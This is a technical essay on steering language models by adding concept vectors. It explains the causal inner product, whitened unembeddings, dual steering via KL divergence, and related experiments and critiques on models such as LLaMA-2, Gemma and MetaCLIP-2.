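The dot product of Mγ_W with γ_Z is γ_WᵀMγ_Z, which is zero by definition. Its dot product with γ_W is the squared length of γ_W under M, which is positive. In the example with gender and capitalization, the inner product that made (2, 1) and (1, 2) orthogonal has an M with rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5). Multiplying this M by (2, 1) gives (6, −3), which points in the same direction as (2, −1).

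To find M, Park and colleagues make an assumption about the vocabulary, because collecting thousands of concept directions and solving for a matrix that makes all the separable ones orthogonal would take far too many word pairs. They assume that λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are uncorrelated over the vocabulary whenever W and Z are causally separable. For example, if every token is equally likely to be picked, learning that a token is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns a list of tokens, not running text, so it could hold even if most French texts were about men.

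To see how this leads to M, let G be a matrix whose columns are the directions of d mutually separable concepts, each scaled to length 1 under M. These columns are orthogonal under M, so GᵀMG is the identity matrix I, and therefore

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

Now let Cov(γ) be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction. The covariance between λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ is

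λ_WᵀCov(γ)λ_Z = γ_WᵀM Cov(γ) Mγ_Z

By assumption, this is zero for every pair of different concepts in G. So GᵀM Cov(γ) MG has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. If we call this matrix D⁻¹ and substitute for M, we get

Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ

If D is the identity, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹. Hence

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ and λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W

In LLaMA-2-7B, using the causal inner product means computing a 4,096-by-4,096 covariance matrix from the 32,000 unembedding vectors and solving one linear system for each concept. Equivalently, one can whiten the unembedding vectors by subtracting their mean and rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. Ordinary dot products between differences of whitened vectors then equal the causal inner products between the original differences.

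Setting D to the identity is a choice that nothing in the theory justifies. Orthogonality leaves d numbers in M undetermined, one for each concept, and Park and colleagues write that they have no principle for picking them. But this matters less for steering than it might seem. If the other assumptions hold, then for any concept in G,

Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W = G⁻ᵀDG⁻¹γ_W

is the clean vector multiplied by that concept's entry in D. A different D would therefore change the strength needed but not the direction. The choice does affect angles between concepts outside G, which are mixtures of those in it.

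### When the vocabulary assumption fails

A vocabulary of four words shows both how the estimate works and how it can go wrong. Keep γ_W = (1, 0) for gender and γ_Z = (0.6, 0.8) for capitalization, and place the words as follows:

- "king" at (−1.6, −0.8)
- "queen" at (0.4, −0.8)
- "King" at (−0.4, 0.8)
- "Queen" at (1.6, 0.8)

Their covariance matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying its inverse by (1, 0) gives (1, −0.75), which is the clean vector from before.

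Removing "Queen" from the vocabulary leaves the directions for gender and capitalization unchanged, but the only capitalized word left is male, so the two concepts are now correlated. The formula then gives a multiple of (1, −0.125), which moves capitalization by 0.5 for every unit of gender, only slightly better than the 0.6 from adding γ_W directly.

Real vocabularies lack words that the tokenizer splits, such as "princess", and a fragment such as "cess" counts as much toward the covariance as a common word. With thousands of tokens, one missing word has little influence, but systematic gaps could matter.

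Park and colleagues include a check of the assumption. They plotted λ_W·γ against λ_Z·γ for every token in LLaMA-2's vocabulary. The values were uncorrelated for male⇒female and English⇒French, and correlated for two verb concepts that are not causally separable. However, this check uses steering vectors that already come from Cov(γ)⁻¹. Substituting them into the covariance gives

γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹Cov(γ)Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z = γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z

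which is just the estimated causal inner product of the two concepts. The plots therefore confirm that these concepts are orthogonal under the estimate, but they are not independent evidence that the estimate is right.

### From "king" to "queen" in 15 contexts

To test the steering vectors, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write contexts whose next word should be "king", and kept 15 for which LLaMA-2-7B ranked "king" first, such as "The lion is the" and "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the". They then added steering vectors to the context embedding at strengths from 0 to 0.4 and recorded the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king".

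The results matched the theorem closely. The male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" but barely changed those of "King". The lower⇒upper vector raised those of "King" instead, and the French⇒Spanish vector had little effect on either.

The researchers also listed the five most likely next tokens for three of the contexts. The top token changed as follows:

| Context | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
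|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Long live the" | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| "The prince matured and eventually became the" | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" | king | king | her | woman | woman |

Steering worked best on "Long live the". "The prince matured" needed a higher strength. At 0.2, its top token was "em", which can begin "emperor" or "empress", and "queen" ranked fifth. In the monarchy context, "queen" never ranked first, although "woman" did.

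Park and colleagues count "her" among the words that reflect the female direction, but I doubt it does here. "The ruler is usually a her" is an unlikely sentence, and the token already ranked fourth without steering, so it was probably the start of "hereditary". The vector may have promoted the token because it is also a female pronoun, in which case the steering would have produced a word unrelated to gender.

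The "Long live the" results also depart slightly from the theorem. "Queen" ranked above "queen" at strengths of 0 and 0.1, but below it from 0.2 onward. If steering had no effect on capitalization, their order could not have changed. The rankings don't show the size of this effect, which may be tiny. Some effect is expected because real word pairs are never exactly parallel.

### The missing Euclidean control

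In these tests, Park and colleagues steered only with vectors of the form Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, never with plain γ_W. The tests therefore show that the causal vector works roughly as predicted, but not that it works better than Euclidean steering.

Part of the missing comparison requires no steering. At the last layer, adding γ_W changes the log-odds for an average pair of concept Z by an amount proportional to γ_W·γ_Z. Euclidean steering therefore has little effect on those log-odds if the ordinary dot products between separable concepts are close to zero, and a large effect if they are large. The researchers compared these dot products with causal inner products for all 27 of their concepts in two models.

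The ordinary inner product worked surprisingly well in LLaMA-2-7B, making most of the separable concepts nearly orthogonal. The causal inner product was still better. For instance, the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the ordinary inner product, but much less under the causal one. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product did not reflect the concepts' meanings, while the causal one still made separable concepts approximately orthogonal.

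The king-to-queen test therefore used the model where the choice of inner product probably matters less. A Euclidean control might well have passed too. Testing Gemma-2B would have been more revealing, but the researchers did not steer it.

The two methods give the same direction when the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions, because Cov(γ) is then a multiple of the identity. Park and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2's initialization or training may have brought it close to this state. They also point out that Gemma uses the same vectors for reading tokens as for predicting them, which may explain why it differs.

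Jiang and colleagues give a more detailed explanation of why ordinary angles sometimes work. In their simplified model of training, gradient descent tends to align a concept's direction in the context embeddings with its direction in the unembedding vectors. When the two are parallel, γ_W is itself a clean steering vector. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two directions was at least 0.97.

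To test the alignment in LLaMA-2, the researchers took 150 passages in two languages from translated books, averaged the differences between their context embeddings, and compared the average with the 27 directions from word pairs. It aligned better with directions for the matching languages than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues caution that their conditions for orthogonality can fail in real models, for example if the two kinds of direction do not match perfectly.

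A practical first step is to compute the cosine between γ_W and Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. If it is close to 1, the choice of inner product hardly matters for that concept. If it is low, the dot products of each vector with the directions of other important concepts will show which vector affects those concepts less at the last layer.

### More concepts than dimensions

No inner product can make all concepts orthogonal to each other if there are more concepts than dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three concepts that can each be switched independently, like the signs of three coordinates, but are represented in a plane. Non-zero vectors that are orthogonal under any inner product are linearly independent, and a plane can contain at most two such vectors. At least one pair of concepts must therefore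 have a non-zero inner product, whatever M is.

A 4,096-dimensional space can likewise hold at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions. Nobody has counted the concepts in a language model, but if there are more than 4,096, some steering vectors must have side effects. Gao and colleagues conclude that overlap between concept directions is a basic geometric constraint and not just the result of noisy estimates, and they base their cylindrical account of steering on it.

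How much this matters depends on how much the concept directions overlap. In a plane, three directions can at best be 60 degrees apart, so steering one concept moves the others by half as much. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. The number of nearly orthogonal directions also grows exponentially with the dimension, so side effects on any one concept can be very small even when there are far more concepts than dimensions.

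Small effects on other concepts can still add up. For N other concepts with random directions, the squares of their cosines with γ_W sum to about N/d. With 40,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, that sum is nearly 10, so the combined movement of the other concepts (the square root of the sum) would be about three times that of the target. But it would consist of thousands of tiny shifts, and a reader might never notice most of them.

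Despite the limit, one can also protect a short list of directions. A vector orthogonal to 20 chosen directions always exists, as long as γ_W is not a linear combination of them.

### Would nonsense concepts also be orthogonal?

Another objection is that orthogonality under the causal inner product may not be evidence of anything a model has learned. The debate began with a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extended the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word is about an animal. In the whitened space, the vector for "animal" was orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", as the paper's theory predicts for a category and its subcategory.

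A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis on emotion words and on five made-up categories of roughly a hundred random words each. The nonsense categories showed the same orthogonality as the animals. Joy and sadness also appeared orthogonal, although the critics expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to the causal inner product. They found the same patterns after replacing Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers, so training could not have caused them.

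Whitening pushes token vectors toward being orthogonal, and it could make them exactly orthogonal if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens. Any made-up categories would then satisfy the predicted relations. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. In Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in magnitude, so finding a cosine near zero is weak evidence of anything.

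One of the hierarchy paper's authors replied under the LessWrong post that the plot of joy and sadness had been made without estimating a vector for joy. When the author estimated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with the vector for sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions. The two vectors were therefore not orthogonal after all, but their cosine was positive, which is still not what the critics expected of opposites.

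The reply also described new control experiments. When the researchers paired subcategories with random parent categories, the cosines were no longer zero, so high dimension alone could not explain the original result. But orthogonality survived when they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which weakened the original evidence more. Every word in the list for "mammal" was also in the list for "animal", and this overlap produces orthogonality by itself. When the researchers estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words, orthogonality still held for the real unembedding vectors but not for the shuffled ones.

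I find this last control convincing for hierarchies, but it does not cover the 27 concepts in the earlier paper. For those, the best evidence that whitening does not make everything orthogonal is that related concepts still overlapped. Verb concepts overlapped with each other, for example, and English⇒French overlapped with French⇒Spanish but not with German⇒Spanish. However, shared words could produce some of this pattern. If "add" is the starting point for both "adds" and "adding", both differences subtract the vector for "add", so their cosine would be about 0.5 even if all three vectors were random. A control with shuffled vectors would show how much of the overlap comes from meaning.

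Golechha and colleagues also argue that a transformation under which opposites look orthogonal makes it impossible to steer in both directions. This does not follow. The vector for "is about sadness" is different from the vector for the contrast sadness⇒joy, which is the joy vector minus the sadness vector. According to the reply, the cosine between sadness and the reverse contrast, joy⇒sadness, was 0.68. Adding sadness⇒joy would therefore reduce sadness, and subtracting it would increase sadness. Another defence of the hierarchy paper, made in correspondence with the critics, is that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two need not be opposites in this geometry. The critics remained concerned about what that means for steering.

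The critique is less serious for someone who only wants to steer, because the log-odds formula holds whether or not a direction reflects something the model has learned. If Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W has a dot product of zero with γ_Z, adding it leaves the log-odds for an average Z pair unchanged, even in a model with random unembedding vectors. The critique does undermine the inference that near-zero values show the vocabulary assumption is correct. High dimension alone did not make ordinary angles work in Gemma-2B, so whitening makes a difference there.

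### The causal inner product at middle layers

The derivation applies only to the context embedding, but most practitioners steer at middle layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28.

One could still add Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W at a middle layer, but the theory doesn't constrain how the later layers would respond. Yao and colleagues warn more generally against using a direction from one layer at another just because both layers have the same number of dimensions.

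*FishBack* (2026) starts from the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighting each token by the model's current probability for it instead of counting all tokens equally. It then converts this covariance into an inner product at the middle layer using the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the hidden state there affect the context embedding. The covariance and the Jacobian both depend on the prompt, so the steering direction does too, whereas Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W is the same for every prompt.

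One can also use the covariance of the hidden states at the steered layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) looks for directions that distinguish the target concept, while penalizing those along which unwanted concepts vary. It then keeps only the part of the target's average displacement that lies along the chosen directions. The aim is similar to that of the causal inner product, but the method relies on example texts, so correlations in those texts can affect the result.

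Neither method tests the original formula. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds theory on the causal inner product, again using context embeddings and unembedding vectors. Nguyen and Leng used a version of this inner product at middle layers, but only to weight pairs of prompts. None of these works compares Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W with plain γ_W as a steering vector at a middle layer. Park and colleagues still listed the geometry of middle layers as an open problem in 2026.

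## Keeping unrelated words unchanged at the output layer

Steering with the causal inner product can keep the log-odds of "King" over "king" constant, but not the probability of either word, because the softmax divides every token's score by the same normalizer, Z. In their 2026 softmax paper, Park and colleagues therefore propose dual steering, which adjusts the direction of each step as the probabilities change.

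### How "friend" gains when we steer toward "mother"

Suppose a model completes "He is my", one of the paper's prompts, with "father" at probability 0.6, "mother" at 0.1 and "friend" at 0.3. Suppose also that the dot product of each word's unembedding vector with a male⇒female probe gives "father" a score of 0, "mother" 2 and "friend" 1.5. The score for "friend" is high although the word has no gender, which can happen when a probe picks up correlated concepts.

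Euclidean steering adds the probe to the context embedding. This multiplies each word's probability by e to the power of strength times score, and the softmax then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose we want "mother" to outweigh "father" by 6 to 1. The odds start at 1 to 6, so they must grow by a factor of 36, which takes a strength of about 1.79. The multipliers are then 1 for "father", 36 for "mother" and 14.7 for "friend". After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.07, 0.42 and 0.51, so "friend" is now the most likely word. Ideally, "father" and "mother" would have swapped probabilities and "friend" would have stayed at 0.3.

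Lowering the score of "friend" does not solve the problem in general. The table shows the result for three scores of "friend", with "mother" ahead of "father" by 6 to 1 in each case.

| Score of "friend" | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

With a score of 0, steering leaves the log-odds of "friend" over "father" unchanged, but the probability of "friend" falls from 0.3 to 0.07. A score of 1 gives the ideal result, but only for this prompt. In another prompt, where the initial probabilities are 0.69 for "father", 0.01 for "mother" and 0.3 for "friend", the same vector at the same strength raises "friend" to 0.63. No fixed vector that raises "mother" relative to "father" can keep the probability of "friend" constant in every context, because the normalizer depends on all the current probabilities.

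### Measuring distance by the change in predictions

To limit unwanted changes, we need a way to measure how much a model's predictions have changed. Park and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. From a distribution P to a distribution Q, it is the sum over all tokens of

P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if Q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under P. It is not symmetric, so the order of P and Q matters.

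For softmax distributions, the KL divergence has a geometric meaning. Let A(λ) be the logarithm of the normalizer, so that log P(y) = λ·γ_y − A(λ). Substituting this into the sum gives

KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ)

where φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] is the average of all unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This average is also the gradient of A. The right-hand side is therefore the height of A at λ′ above the plane that touches A at λ. Mathematicians call a measure built in this way from a convex function a Bregman divergence.

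The vector φ(λ) is the dual coordinate of the context embedding λ. To compute it for "He is my", place the three unembedding vectors in a plane:

- "father" at (0, 0)
- "mother" at (2, 0)
- "friend" at (1.5, 1)

The probe (1, 0) gives these words the scores 0, 2 and 1.5, as before. The dual coordinate φ is 0.6 × (0, 0) + 0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (1.5, 1) = (0.65, 0.3). As long as the unembedding vectors vary in every direction, λ and φ describe the same distribution, and each determines the other.

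A small step Δλ changes the dual coordinate by about Cov[γ|λ]Δλ, where Cov[γ|λ] is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with each token weighted by its current probability. The causal inner product uses the unweighted covariance.

The same matrix also gives the KL divergence that a small step Δλ causes, which is about ½ ΔλᵀCov[γ|λ]Δλ. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that this is half the variance of the logit changes under the model's current probabilities. A step that raises all logits equally therefore causes no divergence, and a small step that changes the logits of only very unlikely words causes almost none. The formula no longer applies if the step is large enough to make those words likely.

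### Two kinds of straight line

Having two sets of coordinates means that there are two ways to go straight from one distribution to another. Let the endpoints be the original distribution for "He is my" and the ideal result. Halfway along each line, the probabilities are:

| Straight line in | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| φ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The midpoint in λ multiplies each word's two probabilities, takes the square root and rescales. This favours words that are likely at both ends, so "friend" gains even though it has the same probability at both endpoints. The midpoint in φ is the ordinary average of the two distributions. (Real models have more tokens than dimensions and may be unable to produce the exact average, in which case the midpoint is the closest distribution they can produce, as measured by the KL divergence from the average.)

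Park and colleagues found the same difference in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. The model strongly favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog at the midpoint in λ between "a black dog" and "a white dog". At the midpoint in φ, it spread its probability over the images that suited either caption.

### Why a probe belongs to the dual space

A probe β is a vector whose dot product with λ gives a number. Unembedding vectors have the same role, and φ is an average of unembedding vectors, so β is the same kind of object as φ. Park and colleagues call adding it to λ a "type mismatch", an objection that Yao and colleagues share. Dual steering adds the probe to φ instead:

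φ(λ_t) = φ(λ_0) + tβ

In the example, adding (1, 0) to (0.65, 0.3) gives (1.65, 0.3). Only "friend" has a non-zero second coordinate, so its probability must remain 0.3. For the first coordinate to be 1.65, "mother" must then have a probability of 0.6 and "father" the remaining 0.1, which matches the ideal result exactly.

Euclidean steering would be appropriate if the concept were a linear function of φ instead of λ. It makes the smallest change, measured by KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀), that raises the average score of the next word to a given level. It went wrong in the example because "friend" raises the average score nearly as well as "mother" does and starts out three times as likely.

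Sometimes we want to control an average. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies robots, for which the concept might be the height an object will reach. In the paper's mathematical model of a robot's policy, moving the policy's parameters in a straight line changes the expected value of such a quantity steadily in one direction.

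### The smallest change that reaches the target

The main theorem about dual steering starts from a probe that gives the probability of the concept exactly, for every context embedding:

P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b)

The function σ converts log-odds into a probability, and b is a constant. A context embedding λ therefore gives the chosen concept probability when β·λ equals a certain number c. Many context embeddings satisfy this condition. Park and colleagues prove that the one with the smallest KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ), if it exists, is on the dual steering path.

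The proof uses the gradient of this divergence with respect to λ, which is φ(λ) − φ(λ_0). At the minimum, moving within the set β·λ = c cannot reduce the divergence, so the gradient must be perpendicular to that set. The only perpendicular direction is β, so φ(λ) − φ(λ_0) = tβ for some scalar t.

This shows that the total change is minimal, but we want to minimize changes in everything except the concept. The second part of the theorem treats each counterfactual pair as a single outcome. "Father" and "mother" become "parent", with a probability of 0.7, and "friend" keeps 0.3. Park and colleagues call this the off-target distribution. They then assume that the probability of each paired word is the probability of its gender times the probability of its outcome. Under this assumption, the divergence splits into two terms:

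KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = m × KL(concept) + KL(off-target)

Here m is the probability of all paired words before steering. It is fixed, and so is the divergence for the concept once we choose c, so minimizing the total minimizes the off-target term. In the example, both methods have a first term of 0.90, but the off-target term is 0.09 for Euclidean steering and 0 for dual steering.

If we reverse the order of the distributions, m becomes the probability of the paired words after steering. Moving probability from "father" and "mother" to "friend" then makes the first term smaller. Park and colleagues use this to explain why Euclidean steering tends to favour unrelated words.

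The assumption about pairs is strong. *FishBack* proves that it holds exactly when all pairs have the same log-odds, so if "father" is six times as likely as "mother", "brother" must also be six times as likely as "sister". For this to be true at every context embedding with a given non-zero score, the difference between the two words' vectors must be the same in every pair, and the probe must be parallel to it. For real pairs, these differences are not even exactly parallel to each other.

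The first part of the theorem requires much less, because its proof works for any direction β, even a meaningless one. A poor probe therefore still gives the smallest total change for a given score, but that score may not correspond to the intended concept. Park and colleagues found that context embeddings on their dual steering paths usually had a lower concept probability than ordinary ones with the same score, so the probe was not exact away from natural text.

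### Computing the path

There is no simple formula for converting φ back to λ, and adding a large multiple of β to φ may give an impossible value. Because φ is an average of unembedding vectors, it must lie within the region they enclose, which is a triangle in the example. When t reaches 1.2, all the probability of "father" has moved to "mother", and φ can move no further in that direction.

Park and colleagues therefore follow the path in small steps:

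1. Compute the current probabilities and Cov[γ|λ].
2. Solve (Cov[γ|λ] + αI)v = β for v, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number.
3. Scale v to length 1, move λ a fixed distance along it, and return to step 1.

If we ignore α, the first direction in the example is proportional to (1, −1.21). For each unit moved along it, the logit of "mother" rises by 2, that of "friend" by 0.29 and that of "father" by 0. The average rise, weighted by the current probabilities, is also 0.29, so "friend" keeps its probability. The direction needed to keep that probability fixed changes to (1, −0.5) halfway along the path and (1, 0.21) at the end. If we kept using the first direction until "mother" was six times as likely as "father", the probability of "friend" would fall to 0.11.

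The term αI is necessary because models are often nearly certain of the next word. Suppose only "father" and "uncle" have noticeable probability. The covariance then reflects how these two words differ, but almost nothing about how "father" differs from "mother". Without α, the equation may have no solution, since φ is already at the edge of the region it can occupy. With α, the solution is close to β/α in directions where the covariance is tiny. The first steps therefore resemble Euclidean steering, except that they avoid changing the relative probabilities of "father" and "uncle".

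Once "mother" has gained some probability, the covariance includes the difference between the genders, and the method can follow the dual path more closely. Park and colleagues observed this in the cosine between β and the actual change in φ, which rose during the first few steps and fell again later, as the path approached another edge. The cosine was lower throughout for Euclidean steering. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds only approximately, and is least accurate when the model is nearly certain.

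Gemma-3-4B, the language model in Park and colleagues' experiments, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and context embeddings with over 2,000 entries, so computing and inverting the full covariance matrix would take more than a trillion multiplications per step. To reduce the computation, they keep only the 20,000 most likely tokens, which changes the matrix very little. They also use the conjugate gradient method, which solves the equation by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the covariance matrix without constructing it.

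With 20 rounds of this method, a step takes about two billion multiplications, whereas Euclidean steering takes one vector addition. By a rough count, two billion multiplications is half of what a 4-billion-parameter model needs to generate a token, so 100 steps would take as much computation as generating about 50 tokens.

### Tests on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues tested four concepts on Gemma-3-4B: three changes of verb form, such as "maintain" to "maintains", and English⇒French. They collected context embeddings from 10,000 web texts and kept those whose three most likely next tokens had the same concept value and a combined probability of at least 0.7. They used some of these embeddings to compute probes and others as starting points for steering.

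MetaCLIP-2 chooses among images instead of words, and the image embeddings act as unembedding vectors. The concepts included yellow⇒green for pictures of coloured shapes and carrot⇒broccoli for photographs. An image with both a cat and a dog counts as unrelated to cat⇒dog, because swapping the animals does not produce a counterpart.

The researchers computed two probes for each concept. One was the difference between the mean embeddings of contexts with and without the concept, and the other was the same difference computed from the embeddings' dual coordinates. They then steered along each probe in both ways and compared the results at equal concept probabilities.

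Three measures tracked the off-target distribution. The first was the total probability of the paired words, which should stay constant. The second was the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering. The third measured changes in ranking: for each outcome, the researchers took the difference between 1/rank before and after, and weighted it by the outcome's original probability. For "He is my", the three measures would be:

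| | Paired words | Off-target KL | Rank change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Euclidean steering | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Dual steering | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods raised the concept probability close to 1, but dual steering generally preserved the off-target distribution better on all three measures. Gemma would continue the test prompt "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and" with "maintain" or "operate". When the researchers steered it toward third-person verbs, dual steering moved the probability directly to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering shifted much of it to the word "to" along the way. When they steered MetaCLIP-2 from cat to dog on "a photo of one cat", Euclidean steering temporarily made a picture of both a cat and a dog the top result.

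These tests provide the Euclidean control that the king-to-queen experiment lacked. However, they omit the causal vector Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, so they don't show whether dual steering improves on it. They also don't show that counterfactual pairs give better probes, because the probes came from ordinary web text and the word pairs served only to select contexts and measure the results.

### When adding the vector works well

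Euclidean steering sometimes preserved the off-target distribution too, when the total probability of the paired words stayed roughly constant and the method could not lower its objective by moving probability to unrelated words. According to Park and colleagues, this is likely if nearly all the probability starts on paired words and the steering direction gives those words higher scores than unrelated ones.

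The difference of means between context embeddings often met this condition. For several concepts, Euclidean steering along it kept the probability of the paired words stable and the off-target KL divergence low. This fits the earlier point that a difference of means needs no conversion, and that the mismatch arises for the other probe, the difference between dual coordinates.

Even with the better direction, Euclidean steering could substantially change the ranking of the off-target outcomes, so Park and colleagues still recommend dual steering. But its benefit is probably smaller for someone who already has a difference of means than for someone who adds the weights of a trained classifier. The researchers also used only prompts where the paired words had a combined probability of at least 0.7, which gave Euclidean steering a relatively good chance of working.

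### The best probe is not the best vector to add

The mismatch also appears at middle layers, where the softmax theory does not apply directly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a continuous range of directions between a good probe and the difference of means. The probe adjusts the difference of means for how much the hidden states vary within each class. Suppose the difference of means is (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second. The fully adjusted probe is then proportional to (1, 1/9). It gives the second coordinate little weight because that coordinate is noisy, even though the concept changes both coordinates equally.

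The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, each direction's effect was measured at the strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The best probes had detection scores of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

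For truthfulness, steering with a near-optimal probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering with the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two was 27 to 56 per cent more effective. Much of that advantage came from finding the direction on one kind of text and steering on another. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for both, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The best probe and the best steering direction still differed in all six cases.

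Probes and steering vectors also need different rules for transfer between models. A steering vector transfers through the linear map from the source model's hidden states to the target's, while a probe transfers through the transpose of the map from target to source. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance. Transferred difference-of-means vectors had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target model's own.

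One remedy is to restrict the probe to directions that later layers respond to. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) does this by projecting the probe onto a chosen set of these directions after every training step. This substantially improved steering and reduced median detection accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The ordinary probes had relied partly on directions that helped detect the concept but had little effect on the output.

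### Carrying the method to middle layers

Park and colleagues derived dual steering only for the softmax layer. *FishBack* tested using the output layer's covariance unchanged at a middle layer. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the resulting direction was almost parallel to the unadjusted one (median cosine about 0.95) and did not reliably improve on Euclidean steering. In GPT-2 Small, it did worse than Euclidean steering at three of four layers.

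Using the Jacobian to include the effect of the intervening layers gave better results. At the same concept probability, the Euclidean version of the method had a median off-target KL divergence 1.3 times as high in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times as high in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as high in Qwen3-8B. For an ordinary difference of means, the ratios were 1.4, 2.2 and 1.8. These figures cover only three verb concepts and, for the two larger models, only early and middle layers. Three quarters of the way through those models, the advantage over the Euclidean version was no longer significant.

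Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, reports much larger differences. When both methods recomputed their direction after every step, the Euclidean paths accumulated about 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence for the same change in the target. Picozzi's Euclidean method follows the gradient of the target, so the comparison provides little evidence about the difference of means, which most people would use. Picozzi also sums the divergence over many small steps, whereas *FishBack* compares only the start and end of each path.

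The advantage in Picozzi's tests also shrank toward the output layer. An operator can estimate this advantage before steering by comparing the predicted KL divergence of the two directions for the same change in the target. Across 11 models, the measured advantage was typically 97 per cent of its predicted value. The operator can therefore check whether the more computationally demanding method is likely to help on a given prompt.

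### From one word to a whole answer

The theorem on dual steering covers only the next word. In a longer text, each steered word also changes the context for later words. Entesari and colleagues analyze this effect for vectors added just before the softmax at every position. They show that the gradient of the KL divergence for a whole response has two parts: the effect on the current word, which the covariance describes, and the effect on the words that follow. For small vectors and a fixed response length, the second part is negligible compared with the first. Their result does not guarantee this for large vectors.

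They also used the covariance as a penalty while searching for vectors that raise a response's score from a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, this gave an average score of 9.60 and a total KL divergence of 47.5 along unsteered responses. Without a penalty, the score was 9.31 and the divergence was 162.2.

Penalizing the ordinary length of the vectors gave a score of 8.39, lower than choosing the best of 256 unsteered responses. But the divergence was only 0.92, so this penalty had prevented almost all steering. A weaker length penalty might have scored higher, and a fair test of the two geometries would compare them at the same divergence.

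## Setting the strength and judging success prompt by prompt

Steering has little visible effect when the strength is too low and makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense when it is too high. The useful range depends on the model, the layer, the concept and the method used to find the vector, and to a lesser degree on the prompt.

### Why stronger steering eventually stops helping

At the last layer, the softmax explains part of the problem. Let s_z be the dot product of the steering vector with token z's unembedding vector, and let s̄ be the average of these scores, weighted by the model's current probabilities. As the strength grows, the probability of z changes at the rate

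P(z) (s_z − s̄)

so it rises only while the token's score is above the average. But steering also raises the average, because it moves probability to tokens with high scores. Suppose a vector for joy gives "gloomy" a score of 0, "cheerful" 1 and "joyful" 2:

| Strength | gloomy | cheerful | joyful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
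| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

"Cheerful" also expresses joy, but its probability peaks at a strength of about 2.25 and then falls as "joyful" becomes more likely. At very high strengths, a single word has nearly all the probability, and the model may repeat it endlessly.

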